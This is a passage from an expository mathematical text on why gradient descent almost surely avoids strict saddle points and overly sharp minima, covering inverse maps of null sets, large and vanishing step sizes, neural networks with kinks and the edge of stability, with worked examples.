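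The inverse of g is also continuously differentiable. The eigenvalues of Dg(x) = I − α∇²f(x) lie between 1 − αL and 1 + αL, so they are all positive and Dg(x) is invertible at every x. By the inverse function theorem, g has a continuously differentiable inverse near each point. Since g is one-to-one and onto, these local inverses agree with the global inverse, which is therefore continuously differentiable everywhere.

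The proof of saddle avoidance does not use the fact that g is onto, because any part of E that lies outside the image of g has no preimage and so adds nothing to g⁻¹(E).

### Why a smooth inverse keeps null sets null

When g has an inverse, the preimage of E is the image of E under that inverse. The inverse is continuously differentiable, so it is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each point it stretches distances by at most some finite factor. To complete step 6, we need to show that a locally Lipschitz map h of n-dimensional space sends every null set E to a null set. The proof below closely follows Panageas and Piliouras, with a slightly cruder constant.

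Each point has a ball around it in which h stretches distances by at most some factor K. Countably many of these balls cover the whole space. Let A be one of them, and let ε be any positive number. Since E is null, we can cover E ∩ A with balls of total volume below ε/(2K)ⁿ. Let C be one of these covering balls, with radius r. Any two points in C ∩ A are at most 2r apart, so their images are at most 2Kr apart. The image of C ∩ A therefore fits in a ball of radius 2Kr, whose volume is (2K)ⁿ times that of C. The balls we get this way cover h(E ∩ A) and have total volume below ε. Since ε was arbitrary, h(E ∩ A) is null. The whole image h(E) is a union of countably many such sets, so it is null too.

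The inverse must be more than continuous, because a continuous map can send a null set to a set of positive length. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The removed intervals have total length 1, so the Cantor set is null. The Cantor function c rises continuously from 0 to 1 but is constant on every removed interval. The function h(x) = x + c(x) is therefore continuous and strictly increasing, and it maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the interval from 0 to 2. It only shifts each removed interval, so the images of these intervals still have total length 1, and the image of the Cantor set must also have length 1. This is possible because h stretches distances by unbounded factors near points of the Cantor set.

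The covering argument works only because the starting volume is exactly zero. With α = 0.9/L, a backward step can multiply volumes by as much as 10ⁿ, and m steps by as much as 10ᵐⁿ. A null set still has zero volume after this expansion. But for a thin band of positive volume around the local null set, the bound quickly becomes too large to be useful as m grows, and the band's preimages could be large.

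### Local inverses are enough

In 2017, Lee and colleagues replaced the requirement that g be a diffeomorphism with a simpler one, that the determinant of Dg(x) be nonzero at every x. This means that Dg(x) is invertible everywhere. Gradient descent with α below 1/L always meets this condition, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues 1 − αλ, which are all positive. The theorem applies to any continuously differentiable map with this property, so they could treat other algorithms in the same paper.

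Such a map need not have a global inverse, because it may not be one-to-one. But its derivative is invertible everywhere, so by the inverse function theorem every point has a neighbourhood U on which g is one-to-one and has a continuously differentiable inverse. This local inverse maps E ∩ g(U) onto g⁻¹(E) ∩ U, which is therefore null by the covering argument. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover the whole space, so g⁻¹(E) is a countable union of null sets and is itself null.

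The following function satisfies the 2017 condition but not the original one:

f(x, y) = (x² + y²)/2 − eˣ cos y.

With α = 1, a step of gradient descent is

g(x, y) = (eˣ cos y, −eˣ sin y).

The determinant of Dg is −e²ˣ, which is never zero. But adding 2π to y does not change g(x, y), so every point that g reaches has infinitely many preimages, spaced 2π apart. The eigenvalues of Dg are eˣ and −eˣ. g has a fixed point near (1.668, 5.032), where these eigenvalues are about ±5.3 and those of the Hessian are about −4.3 and 6.3. This point is a strict saddle, and since both eigenvalues of Dg have magnitude above 1, the only trajectory that stays near it for ever is the one that starts exactly there. Its stable set consists of the saddle and all the points that land exactly on it after finitely many steps. This set is countably infinite, so it has measure zero.

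The preimage argument is also useful where there is no saddle. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) applies it to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, to prove that different input texts almost surely give different internal representations. The exceptional parameter settings form a null set, so a random initialisation avoids them, but training could in principle move the parameters into that set. The proof rules this out by showing that, under a gradient descent step with a learning rate between 0 and 1, the preimage of every null set is null. So if the initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, their distribution still has a density after any finite number of steps.

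The paper replaces the Lipschitz-gradient assumption with the fact that the loss is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. The determinant of Dg is then real-analytic too, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a null set. It is therefore enough to find one parameter setting where the determinant is nonzero, and setting all parameters to zero gives one. The determinant may still be zero on a null set, but the local-inverse argument handles the rest of the space.

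This result covers only a finite number of steps, so it would not be enough to prove saddle avoidance. The limit of a run usually has no density, since the runs may all end at a few minima. The proof of saddle avoidance starts from the null sets Wᵢ and works back to the starting points, a finite number of steps at a time, so it never uses the distribution of the limit.

### When the saddles form a curve or surface

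In 2016, Lee and colleagues left open whether the restriction to countably many saddles was necessary. A function without saddles illustrates the difficulty with uncountably many critical points. Let f(x, y) = x²/2 on the plane. Every point of the y-axis is a minimum, and gradient descent with α below 1 moves each starting point horizontally towards the axis. The stable set of each minimum is a horizontal line, which is null, but together these lines fill the plane. So gradient descent converges to some minimum with probability one, even though it has probability zero of converging to any particular minimum.

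For strict saddles, each local null set W accounts for all the saddles in its neighbourhood, so we only have to show that countably many of these neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles. Panageas and Piliouras did this with Lindelöf's lemma, which states that if a collection of open sets covers a set in n-dimensional space, then countably many of them also cover it.

The proof uses balls with rational radii and centres with rational coordinates, of which there are only countably many. Every strict saddle x* lies in such a ball small enough to fit inside the neighbourhood B(x*). For each ball that arises in this way, we choose one saddle whose neighbourhood contains the ball and keep that neighbourhood. This leaves at most countably many neighbourhoods, and every strict saddle lies in one of them. The same lemma supplied the countable covers in the two proofs about null sets above.

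For the function 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, with its line of strict saddles (½, w, 1 − w), we can check the result by direct calculation. The gradient is (2y + 2z − 2, 2x − 1, 2x − 1) and L is 2√2, so the theorem covers step sizes below about 0.354. Let

q = √2(x − ½) − (y + z − 1).

One step of gradient descent multiplies q by 1 + 2√2α, or about 1.28 for α = 0.1. Since q is zero at every saddle, a run can converge only if q starts at zero. If it does, each step multiplies x − ½ and y + z − 1 by 1 − 2√2α, about 0.72, and the run converges. The starting points that lead to a saddle therefore form exactly the plane q = 0.

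The difference y − z stays constant during a run because the y and z components of the gradient are equal. A start with q = 0 therefore converges to the saddle with w = (1 + y − z)/2. There are uncountably many saddles, but countably many balls cover them. Balls of radius 1 around the saddles with w = 0, ±1, ±2, … are enough, because neighbouring centres are √2 apart. We can take the same null set, the plane q = 0, for each of these balls.

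### Functions without a global Lipschitz constant

The assumption that ∇f is L-Lipschitz on the whole space excludes many simple functions. Cubic polynomials fail it because their second derivatives are unbounded. Nesterov's function also fails it, because its Hessian has the unbounded entry 3y² − 1. Lee and colleagues used this function to illustrate their 2016 theorem, but Panageas and Piliouras note that the theorem does not apply to it.

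They solve this by restricting attention to a forward-invariant region S, meaning that g maps S into itself. If S is open and convex, all eigenvalues of the Hessian lie between −L and L in S, and α is below 1/L, then the starting points in S that lead to a strict saddle form a null set. The proof is the same as before, except that every preimage is restricted to S. A run that starts in S never leaves, so the Hessian bound holds at every iterate. Without invariance, a run could leave S, pass through a region where g maps sets of positive volume to null sets, and return to S on the stable set of a saddle.

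For Nesterov's function, Panageas and Piliouras use such a region, the box S = (−1, 1) × (−2, 2), with α = 1/12. On this box 3y² − 1 is below 11, so α is below 1/L. One step multiplies x by 11/12 and sends y to (13y − y³)/12. This increases with y throughout the box, because y² is below 13/3 there, and it equals 1.5 at y = 2. So g sends S into the smaller box where |x| is below 11/12 and |y| is below 1.5, and S is forward-invariant. The map g does not send S onto itself, but it has a smooth inverse on its image, which is all that step 6 requires.

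Schaeffer and McCalla give a larger region for the same function, the strip where |y| is below √(11/3), or about 1.91, with no restriction on x. There the Hessian eigenvalue 3y² − 1 is below 10, and they take α = 1/10. The strip is forward-invariant, since g maps it to points with |y| below about 1.40. The step size equals 1/L exactly, but Dg is still invertible at every point of the strip, because the eigenvalue reaches 10 only on the edges, which the open strip excludes.

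The proof uses the convexity of S only to show that g is one-to-one. That step needs the inequality ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. We get it from the bound on the Hessian by integrating along the straight segment from x to y, which has to lie in S. The 2017 version does not need g to be one-to-one, so we can drop the convexity requirement.

This is useful for coercive functions, those that tend to infinity in every direction. Schaeffer and McCalla note that for these functions L does not have to be global, because the set where f is at most c is bounded and closed for every c. Let S be the set where f is below c, and let G be an upper bound on the length of the gradient there. Take L to be a bound on the Hessian at all points within distance G of S. If α is below both 1 and 1/L, the segment from any x in S to g(x) has length at most G, so the bound L holds along it. A standard estimate then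 gives

f(g(x)) ≤ f(x) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

The value of f does not increase, so g(x) is also in S. Nesterov's function is coercive, and for c = 0.01, S is shaped like an hourglass, with a half-width in the x-direction of about 0.14 at the saddle and 0.72 at y = ±1. S is not convex, so we need local inverses here. The permitted step size depends on c and, for this function, shrinks towards zero as c grows.

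### Where each assumption enters

The numbers in the table refer to the steps of the proof. Some of the assumptions are alternatives to one another.

| Assumption | Step | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| The Hessian at the saddle has a negative eigenvalue | 1 | An unstable direction, so that the local set W is null |
| f has continuous second derivatives | 1 and 6 | A continuously differentiable map g, for the manifold theorem and the inverse function theorem |
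| The step size is constant | 1 and 4 | A single map g, so that the later part of a run is again a trajectory of g |
| There are at most countably many saddles | 2 | A countable list of neighbourhoods; Lindelöf's lemma makes this assumption unnecessary |
| The run converges to a strict saddle | 3 | A step after which the run stays in one neighbourhood |
| The gradient is L-Lipschitz and α is below 1/L | 1 and 6 | A smooth inverse of g, which Shub's version of the manifold theorem needs near the saddle and step 6 needs everywhere |
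| Alternative: the determinant of Dg is nonzero everywhere | 1 and 6 | Local inverses, which serve the same purposes |
| Alternative to a global L: a forward-invariant region with a bound L on the Hessian | 6 | Invertibility at every point that the run visits |
| The forward-invariant region is convex | 6 | A one-to-one map g; unnecessary with local inverses |
| The distribution of the starting point has a density | After 7 | Probability zero for any null set of starting points |

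## Large step sizes, singular maps and minima that are too sharp

The proof assumes that α is below 1/L so that the iteration map g has a smooth inverse. People who train neural networks often take larger steps, and many losses have no finite L. Musat and Boumal proved in 2025 that gradient descent still avoids strict saddles for almost every step size, however large. With large steps, the same reasoning also rules out convergence to some minima.

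### Folds and flattened regions

If α is greater than 1/L, the Hessian may have an eigenvalue λ equal to 1/α at some points, and then the corresponding eigenvalue of Dg(x), 1 − αλ, is zero. At such a singular point, Dg(x) maps some nonzero vector to zero, so it has no inverse.

Nesterov's function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 shows what usually happens there. With α = 1/12, one step sends y to (13y − y³)/12. This expression increases up to y = √(13/3), about 2.08, where the curvature in the y-direction is exactly 12, and then decreases. So g folds the plane along that line, and likewise along y ≈ −2.08. Every value of y between about −1.50 and 1.50 therefore has three preimages instead of one. The preimages of 0 are 0 and ±√13, so the distant lines y = ±√13 also belong to the stable set of the saddle.

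These folds do no harm to the proof. The preimage of a null set may have three pieces, but each piece is null. The proof fails only if the singular points fill a region of positive volume. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, give an example in one variable:

f(x) = x⁴/2 − 3x² + 8 if |x| ≤ 2, and f(x) = x² otherwise.

This function has minima at ±√3 and a local maximum at 0, which counts as a strict saddle. If α = 1/2, one step from any x with |x| > 2 leads to x − ½ · 2x = 0, so every such start lands exactly on the maximum and stays there. If α = 1/4, a step from the same region only halves x, so the region does not collapse to a point.

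### Ponomarev's criterion

Ponomarev proved in 1987 that a continuously differentiable map g has the Luzin N⁻¹ property exactly when Dg(x) is invertible for almost every x, meaning that the set Σ of singular points is null. We therefore don't have to check the property directly by examining the preimage of every null set, which would be hopeless. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar call maps with the Luzin N⁻¹ property non-singular.

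Suppose first that Σ is null, and let E be any null set. The determinant of Dg is continuous, so the complement of Σ is open. The part of g⁻¹(E) outside Σ is then null by the earlier argument with local inverses. The part inside Σ is null because it is a subset of Σ.

Suppose that Σ has positive volume. By Sard's theorem, the image g(Σ) is null. To see why, divide a unit cube into Nⁿ small cubes of side 1/N. If a small cube contains a singular point, g flattens it in at least one direction. Its image fits into a slab that measures at most C/N in n − 1 directions and at most ε/N in the remaining one, where C is a constant and ε tends to zero as N grows. Each slab has volume at most Cⁿ⁻¹ε/Nⁿ, so all the slabs together have volume at most Cⁿ⁻¹ε, which tends to zero. Thus g(Σ) is a null set whose preimage is not null, because the preimage contains Σ.

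The 2017 theorem of Lee and colleagues required Dg(x) to be invertible at every x. Musat and Boumal use Ponomarev's criterion and the Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version of the local theorem to weaken this requirement. They show that if g is continuously differentiable and Dg(x) is invertible for almost every x, then g avoids its unstable fixed points. Dg(x) may be singular at the saddle itself.

### A smooth function that sends a region onto its saddle

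The second derivative in the one-variable example jumps at ±2, but the collapse can also happen with smooth functions. Musat and Boumal constructed an example in two variables that has derivatives of every order. Within distance 1 of the origin, the function equals (x₁² − x₂²)/2, which has a strict saddle at the origin. Beyond distance 2, it equals ½‖x‖², a round bowl. A smooth weight blends the two formulas in the ring between.

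The gradient of ½‖x‖² is x, so with α = 1 a step from any point beyond distance 2 leads to x − x = 0, the saddle. The function has a minimum somewhere in the ring, because it is negative at some points of the inner disc, grows without bound, and has no minimum in the inner disc or beyond distance 2. But gradient descent started beyond distance 2 jumps over the ring.

The local theorem still holds in this example. In the inner disc, g(x) = (0, 2x₂), so only the points with x₂ = 0 stay there forever, and they form a null set. But the preimage of the origin has infinite area. The step size α = 1 also exceeds even 2/L. Along the x₂-axis, the slope of f rises from −1 at x₂ = 1 to 2 at x₂ = 2, so the curvature is at least 3 somewhere in between, and therefore L ≥ 3.

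A small change in the step size removes the problem. With α = 0.9, a step in the outer region multiplies x by 0.1. The starting point (3, 3) goes to (0.3, 0.3), then to (0.03, 0.57) and about (0.003, 1.08), the last of which is outside the inner disc again. Only α = 1 collapses the outer region, because every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is 1.

### Step sizes up to 2/L

Schaeffer and McCalla had extended the range of step sizes in 2020, before the general result. They take a function with continuous second derivatives on a convex, forward-invariant region, with an L-Lipschitz gradient there, and allow any α below 2/L under two conditions:

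- The points where the Hessian has the eigenvalue 1/α form a null set.
- None of these points is a saddle.

A uniformly random start in the region then converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. The condition on volume gives g the Luzin N⁻¹ property, and the condition on saddles makes g locally invertible where Shub's version of the manifold theorem requires it. In particular, the step size α = 1/L is allowed if the largest curvature occurs only on a null set.

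Their example of a collapse at exactly 1/L, mentioned earlier, is

f(x, y) = y²/4 − q(y)x²,

where q equals 1 for y up to 10, equals −1 from y = 30 onwards and changes smoothly in between. The origin is a strict saddle with Hessian eigenvalues −2 and 1/2. Close to the y-axis, the curvature of f is at most 2 in magnitude, so 1/L is 1/2. With this step size, g sends every point with y ≥ 30 to (0, ¾y). The new point is on the y-axis, where x stays zero and each step reduces y by a quarter. From (5, 40), for example, the iterates are (0, 30), (0, 22.5), (0, 16.9) and so on towards the saddle.

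At the saddle, Dg has the eigenvalues 2 and 3/4, so it is invertible and the example violates only the condition on volume.

Schaeffer and McCalla chose 2/L because it is the limit for convex quadratics. Gradient descent on ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, with all eigenvalues of A positive, converges from every starting point if and only if α is below 2/L. That limit matters for reaching the minimum but has no bearing on saddles. Musat and Boumal point out that the condition on volume is hard to check for a given function and step size, and they show that the condition on saddles is unnecessary.

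### Almost every step size works

The general theorem assumes only that f has continuous second derivatives on all of n-dimensional space. Under this assumption, gradient descent avoids the strict saddles of f for almost every step size α > 0. The theorem requires neither a Lipschitz gradient nor an upper limit on α.

Strict saddles are unstable fixed points at every step size, so by Ponomarev's criterion it is enough to show that for almost every α the singular points of the map form a null set. Musat and Boumal do this by treating α as one more coordinate. Let S be the set of all pairs (x, α) for which

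det(I − α∇²f(x)) = 0.

This is a closed set in a space of n + 1 dimensions, and we can slice it in two ways.

For each fixed x, the determinant is a polynomial in α of degree at most n. It is not the zero polynomial, because at α = 0 the matrix is the identity and the determinant is 1. So it has at most n roots, which are the values 1/λ for the nonzero eigenvalues λ of the Hessian at x. The slice of S at x therefore contains finitely many values of α and has length zero.

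Fubini's theorem lets us compute the volume of S by adding up the volumes of its slices in either direction. The slices for fixed x add up to zero, so S has volume zero, and the slices for fixed α must also add up to zero. Since no slice has negative volume, almost every slice for fixed α has volume zero. Each of these slices is the set of singular points of the map with step size α, so that set has volume zero for almost every α.

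In one variable, S is the graph of α = 1/f″(x). The horizontal line at height α meets this graph in a set of positive length only if f″ equals 1/α on a set of positive length.

At most countably many step sizes are exceptional. Each x is a singular point for at most n values of α, so within any ball, the volumes of the singular sets for different step sizes add up to at most n times the volume of the ball. For any k, only finitely many of these sets can have volume above 1/k, so only countably many can have positive volume.

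The exceptional step sizes can be dense even when there are only countably many. For example, suppose the second derivative of f is 1 + c(x) between 0 and 1, where c is the Cantor function. On the intervals where c is constant, it takes every value k/2ᵐ strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient descent map is therefore singular on a set of positive length for every α = 1/(1 + k/2ᵐ), and these step sizes are dense between 1/2 and 1. Without more information about f, the theorem for almost every α cannot guarantee that a particular step size, such as 0.7, is not an exception. The older theorem applies to 0.7 if 0.7 is below 1/L.

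If f is real-analytic, the determinant is zero either everywhere or only on a null set, as in the proof about transformers. A step size is therefore exceptional only if 1/α is an eigenvalue of the Hessian at every point, and there are at most n such step sizes.

In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) make the stronger claim that an analytic loss has no exceptional step sizes if at least one Hessian eigenvalue varies from point to point. Nesterov's function is a counterexample. Its eigenvalue 3y² − 1 varies, but the other eigenvalue is 1 everywhere, so a step with α = 1 maps the whole plane onto the y-axis, which has measure zero, and the Luzin N⁻¹ property fails. In their 2025 paper, they claim the property only for almost every step size, which is correct. Gradient descent still avoids the saddle of Nesterov's function at α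 = 1, because only countably many starting values of y lead to convergence to zero. This shows that the Luzin N⁻¹ property, though sufficient for saddle avoidance, is not necessary.

Muşat and Boumal also use the theorem to study step sizes that vary during a run. They show that, for common schedules and almost every initial step size, all the maps in the sequence have the property.

### Neural networks with kinks

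Many neural networks use the ReLU function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. Their losses therefore lack continuous second derivatives, and the theorem does not apply as it stands. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that the Lipschitz condition also fails for deep ReLU networks with the cross-entropy loss, a standard loss for classification. In their 2025 paper, they prove that the gradient descent map still has the Luzin N⁻¹ property for almost every step size. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, any training data and any analytic loss function, provided that the activation functions are analytic apart from isolated kinks.

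Networks are difficult to handle because they apply one function after another. Each function may be analytic almost everywhere while the composition is not, because the inner function may take values only in the null set where the outer one is not analytic. For example, let h(x, y) be zero except on the line y = 0, where it equals a nowhere differentiable function g(x). Then h is analytic outside a null set, but composing it with the map that sends x to (x, 0) gives g.

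In a neural network, the weights prevent this. A layer multiplies the previous layer's output z by a weight matrix W and then applies the activation function. If z is not zero, changing W can move Wz in every direction, so only a null set of matrices puts Wz on a kink. If z is zero throughout an open set of earlier weights, Wz is zero there too, and the layer's output is constant. The proof shows, one layer at a time, that the boundary between these two cases is null. The loss is therefore analytic on an open set of weights whose complement is null. This open set has at most countably many connected pieces, and the determinant argument works on each.

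The result provides the global part of the saddle-avoidance argument. The local part still needs g to be continuously differentiable near the saddle, so it does not cover saddles at a kink. The case of recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights, remains open. Forcing weights to be equal restricts the parameters to a lower-dimensional subspace, which might lie largely inside the null set that the proof discards. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar conjecture that the property also holds for recurrent networks.

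*Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) uses a similar argument for functions made of finitely many smooth pieces. It multiplies every step size in a sequence by the same constant c. For almost every c and almost every starting point, the iterates never reach a point where one of the pieces lacks a proper gradient, whichever piece the method uses at each step.

### Minima as unstable fixed points

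A minimum is also a fixed point of g, but it can be unstable. If the Hessian at a minimum has an eigenvalue λ above 2/α, then 1 − αλ is below −1. Along the corresponding eigenvector, a step from near the minimum overshoots it and lands farther away on the other side, and the next step overshoots by more. The minimum is therefore an unstable fixed point, and the theorem applies to unstable fixed points whether they are saddles or minima.

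The sharpness of a minimum is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there. For almost every α, gradient descent avoids all minima with sharpness above 2/α. This holds even if these minima form a curve or a surface, because the countable cover works for any set of unstable fixed points. If α is below 2/L, no minimum has sharpness above 2/α. At a minimum with sharpness exactly 2/α, Dg has the eigenvalue −1, which corresponds to a center direction, and the theorem does not cover this case.

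Ahn, Zhang and Sra published a version of this result in 2022, assuming that g has the Luzin N⁻¹ property and that Dg is invertible at every minimum. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar verified these assumptions in 2024 for linear networks with a squared loss. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions.

In a linear network, the minima form a smooth manifold, and every nonzero Hessian eigenvalue tends to infinity as one moves out along it. Each of these eigenvalues therefore has a positive smallest value on the manifold. Once α is large enough, all the minima are unstable, and from almost every starting point gradient descent converges to none of them. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar take α so large that every nonzero eigenvalue exceeds 2/α, which keeps Dg invertible at the minima. The Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version does not require invertibility, so only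 the largest eigenvalue has to exceed 2/α at every minimum, which may happen at a smaller step size.

Showing that preimages of null sets are null can be enough to prove that almost no run converges to a minimum, even without the manifold theorem. *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics* (2026) considers idealised versions of methods like Muon, an optimizer for neural networks, in which the step depends only on the direction of the gradient. The steps then do not shrink near the minimum, so a run can converge only if it lands exactly on the minimum after finitely many steps. The starting points of such runs form a countable union of preimages of a single point, the minimum. The paper shows that the map's singular points form a null set, so this union is also null, and at any constant step size almost every run has no limit. In one variable, the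 method moves x by α towards zero at each step, and it reaches zero only from whole multiples of α.

### A loss with a curve of minima

The function

f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

is the loss of a linear network with two weights that should turn the input 1 into the output 1. Its gradient is (uv − 1)(v, u), so the critical points are the origin and the hyperbola uv = 1. The Hessian has the diagonal entries v² and u² and the off-diagonal entry 2uv − 1.

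At the origin, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 0 and its off-diagonal entries are −1, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle. On the hyperbola, the off-diagonal entries are 1. The determinant u²v² − 1 is zero and the trace is u² + v², so the eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². All points of the hyperbola are global minima. The flattest are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2, and the sharpness grows without bound far out along the hyperbola.

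There are no exceptional step sizes here. The determinant of Dg is a polynomial in u and v, and for v = 0 it equals 1 − α² − αu², so no α makes it zero everywhere. At α = 1 it vanishes at the saddle, but this does not matter with the Hirsch–Pugh–Shub version.

With α = 0.2, the threshold 2/α is 10, so gradient descent avoids every minimum with u² + v² above 10. On the branch with positive u and v, this leaves only the minima with u between about 0.32 and 3.15.

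The minimum (4, 0.25), for instance, has sharpness of about 16.06, so Dg has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 · 16.06, or about −2.21. If we start very close to it, at (4, 0.26), the error uv − 1 is 0.04, then −0.09, 0.20, −0.43, 0.95, −2.07, 4.11 and −5.77. In the early steps the error changes sign and its size a little more than doubles each time, as expected from the eigenvalue. The loss rises from 0.0008 to about 17. The next step happens to lead to about (0.64, 1.33), where the sharpness is low, and the run then converges to a minimum at about (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is about 2.4.

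Some starting points do converge to the saddle at the origin. A step from a point on the line v = −u stays on that line and multiplies u by 1 − α(1 + u²). With α = 0.2, every starting point on the line with |u| below 3 converges to the origin, and (2, −2) reaches it in a single step.

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, determined the outcome for almost every start. If α is below 1, gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost every start that satisfies

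u² + v² + √((u² + v²)² − 16(uv − 1)) < 8/α,

and from almost no start where the left-hand side is larger than 8/α. For the start (4, 0.26), the left-hand side is about 32, below the limit of 40. At (3, −3) it is exactly 40, and the run alternates between (3, −3) and (−3, 3).

Liang and Montúfar proved that every disc around a boundary point of this region, however small, contains starts that converge to the saddle and starts that converge to minima of any sharpness from 2 upwards. The starts that converge to minima with sharpness above 2/α form a null set, but every such disc contains some of them. Liang and Montúfar attribute this behaviour to folding. On the diagonal u = v, a step sends u to (1 + α)u − αu³. This is the same cubic map as for the y-coordinate of Nesterov's function, and some points again have three preimages.

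If α is above 1, then 2/α is below 2, so all the minima are too sharp. From almost every start, gradient descent then does not converge to a minimum, but the theorem does not cover what happens instead. Moon (2026) shows in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* that for α between 1 and √5 − 1 (about 1.24), the iterates approach a cycle of two points on the diagonal from almost every start in an explicit region. With α = 1.1, u and v jump together between about 0.81 and 1.12, on either side of the minimum at 1.

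The upper limit √5 − 1 comes from the stability of the cycle. Two steps of gradient descent multiply a small deviation along the diagonal by 9 − 2(1 + α)², which is 0.18 at α = 1.1 and reaches −1 at α = √5 − 1. Beyond that value the cycle is unstable too. Its two points are fixed points of the map that takes two steps at once. As Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar observe, a composition of maps with the Luzin N⁻¹ property also has this property, so the avoidance theorem applies to the two-step map and excludes convergence to the cycle.

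### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when gradient descent trains a neural network on its full training set, the sharpness tends to settle around 2/α. They named this regime the edge of stability. The loss in this regime goes up and down from step to step but still falls in the long run. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/α as a universal threshold, documented across architectures, datasets and loss functions.

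Where the avoidance theorem applies, a run that converges almost surely ends at a point with sharpness at most 2/α. But the theorem does not explain why the sharpness hovers near that value during training, or why a run near an unstable minimum doesn't diverge.

MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, analyse the second question for losses of the form ½(F(x) − y)², where F has a single output and several parameters. Under their assumptions, the minima form a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. They describe a point near this surface by the nearest minimum and the signed distance d from it. In suitable units, one step sends d to approximately

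(1 − αλ)d + d³,

where λ is the sharpness at the nearest minimum. If λ is slightly above 2/α, the linear term makes d change sign and grow, but the cubic term has the opposite sign and limits the growth. Meanwhile the nearest minimum moves along the surface as if by gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to d². The oscillation that makes a sharp minimum unstable thus pushes the run towards flatter ones.

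What happens next depends on the sharpness of the flattest minimum. If it is below 2/α, the oscillation dies out once the run passes the threshold, and the run converges to a minimum that is flat enough but usually not the flattest. If it equals 2/α, the run keeps oscillating as it approaches the flattest minimum at a power-law rate. If it is slightly above 2/α, the run approaches a cycle of two points around the flattest minimum. For ½(uv − 1)², these cases correspond to α below 1, equal to 1 and slightly above 1, and the last case agrees with Moon's cycle.

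These results apply to runs that start close to the minima, and the preference for flat minima does not hold for all starts. When Liang and Montúfar sampled starts at random from a small set that crosses the boundary of the convergence region, the runs that converged ended at minima with a wide range of sharpness. They proved that this range includes every possible value below 2/α, however small the set is.

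## Step sizes that change during the run

People often change the step size during a run. A schedule fixes the sequence α₀, α₁, α₂, … in advance, usually with decreasing values, while a line search chooses each step size by testing values of f. Gradient descent still avoids strict saddles under the common schedules and under a slightly modified line search, but the proof for a constant step size does not apply directly.

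### A different map at every step

When the step size follows a schedule, step k applies the map g_k(x) = x − α_k∇f(x). A strict saddle x* is a fixed point of every g_k, and every g_k expands the directions of negative curvature there. But the center-stable manifold theorem applies to repeated use of a single map. It produces a surface that this map sends into itself, and a different map at the next step may move points off that surface.

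Some schedules reduce to a single map. If the step size changes only finitely often, the constant-step theorem applies after the last change, and we can pull its null set back through the earlier maps. Schaeffer and McCalla covered this case in 2020 for step sizes below 2/L. They also covered rules of the form α_{k+1} = h(α_k), where h is a contraction with a positive fixed point, by treating the pair (x, α) as following a single map. The argument fails if the fixed point is 0, because the joint map then has no expanding direction at (x*, 0).

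The manifold theorem also has versions for sequences of maps, for example in Katok and Hasselblatt's 1995 textbook on dynamical systems. These versions require every map to expand the unstable directions by at least some common factor above 1. If the Hessian at the saddle has a negative eigenvalue −c, then g_k multiplies the corresponding coordinate by 1 + cα_k. This factor tends to 1 as α_k tends to 0, so there is no common factor above 1.

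### Growth under a shrinking step

The function f(y) = −y²/2 has a maximum at 0, which counts as a strict saddle, and step k of gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + α_k. The table compares how much expansion remains under four schedules that start with α₀ = 1.

| Step size α_k | y_k/y₀ after k steps | Steps until y has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2ᵏ | 10 |
| 1/√(k + 1) | proportional to e^(2√k)/√k for large k | 24 |
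| 1/(k + 1) | k + 1 | 999 |
| 1/(k + 1)² | tends to about 3.68 | never |

A constant step size gives exponential growth, while α₀/(k + 1) gives polynomial growth, in general proportional to k^α₀. With α₀ = 0.1, thousandfold growth takes 73 steps at a constant step size and about 6 × 10²⁹ steps under the schedule 0.1/(k + 1). Either way, y eventually leaves any neighbourhood of 0 unless it starts at 0.

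The sum of the step sizes determines whether y grows without bound. After k steps, the coordinate for a Hessian eigenvalue λ is its starting value times the product of the factors 1 − λα_j, and this product behaves roughly like e^(−λ(α₀ + … + α_{k−1})). If the sum diverges, coordinates with positive λ shrink to zero and those with negative λ grow without bound.

If the sum of the step sizes is finite, the iterates converge, but usually not to a critical point. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2019), in *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points: The case of vanishing step-sizes*, illustrate this with x² − y². With steps of 1/√k or 1/k, gradient descent leaves the saddle, but with steps of 1/k⁴ it converges to a point where the gradient is not zero.

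Summable steps can prevent convergence to a minimum in the same way. On y²/2, the steps 1/(k + 2)² multiply y by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors is 1/2, so every run converges to the point halfway between its start and the minimum. In general, suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, every α_k is below 1/L and the sum of the steps is finite. Undoing step k stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α_kL), and the product of these bounds is finite. The map from starting point to limit therefore has a Lipschitz inverse on its image, so for any given null set, almost every starting point leads to a limit outside it. Gradient descent then avoids saddles only because it stops too early, and it misses any isolated minimum for the same reason.

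### Steps of order at least 1/k

Lee and colleagues had left the case of vanishing step sizes open. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang gave the first answer, for step sizes α_k that tend to zero but are at least c/k for some constant c > 0 and all large k. The sum of these step sizes therefore diverges.

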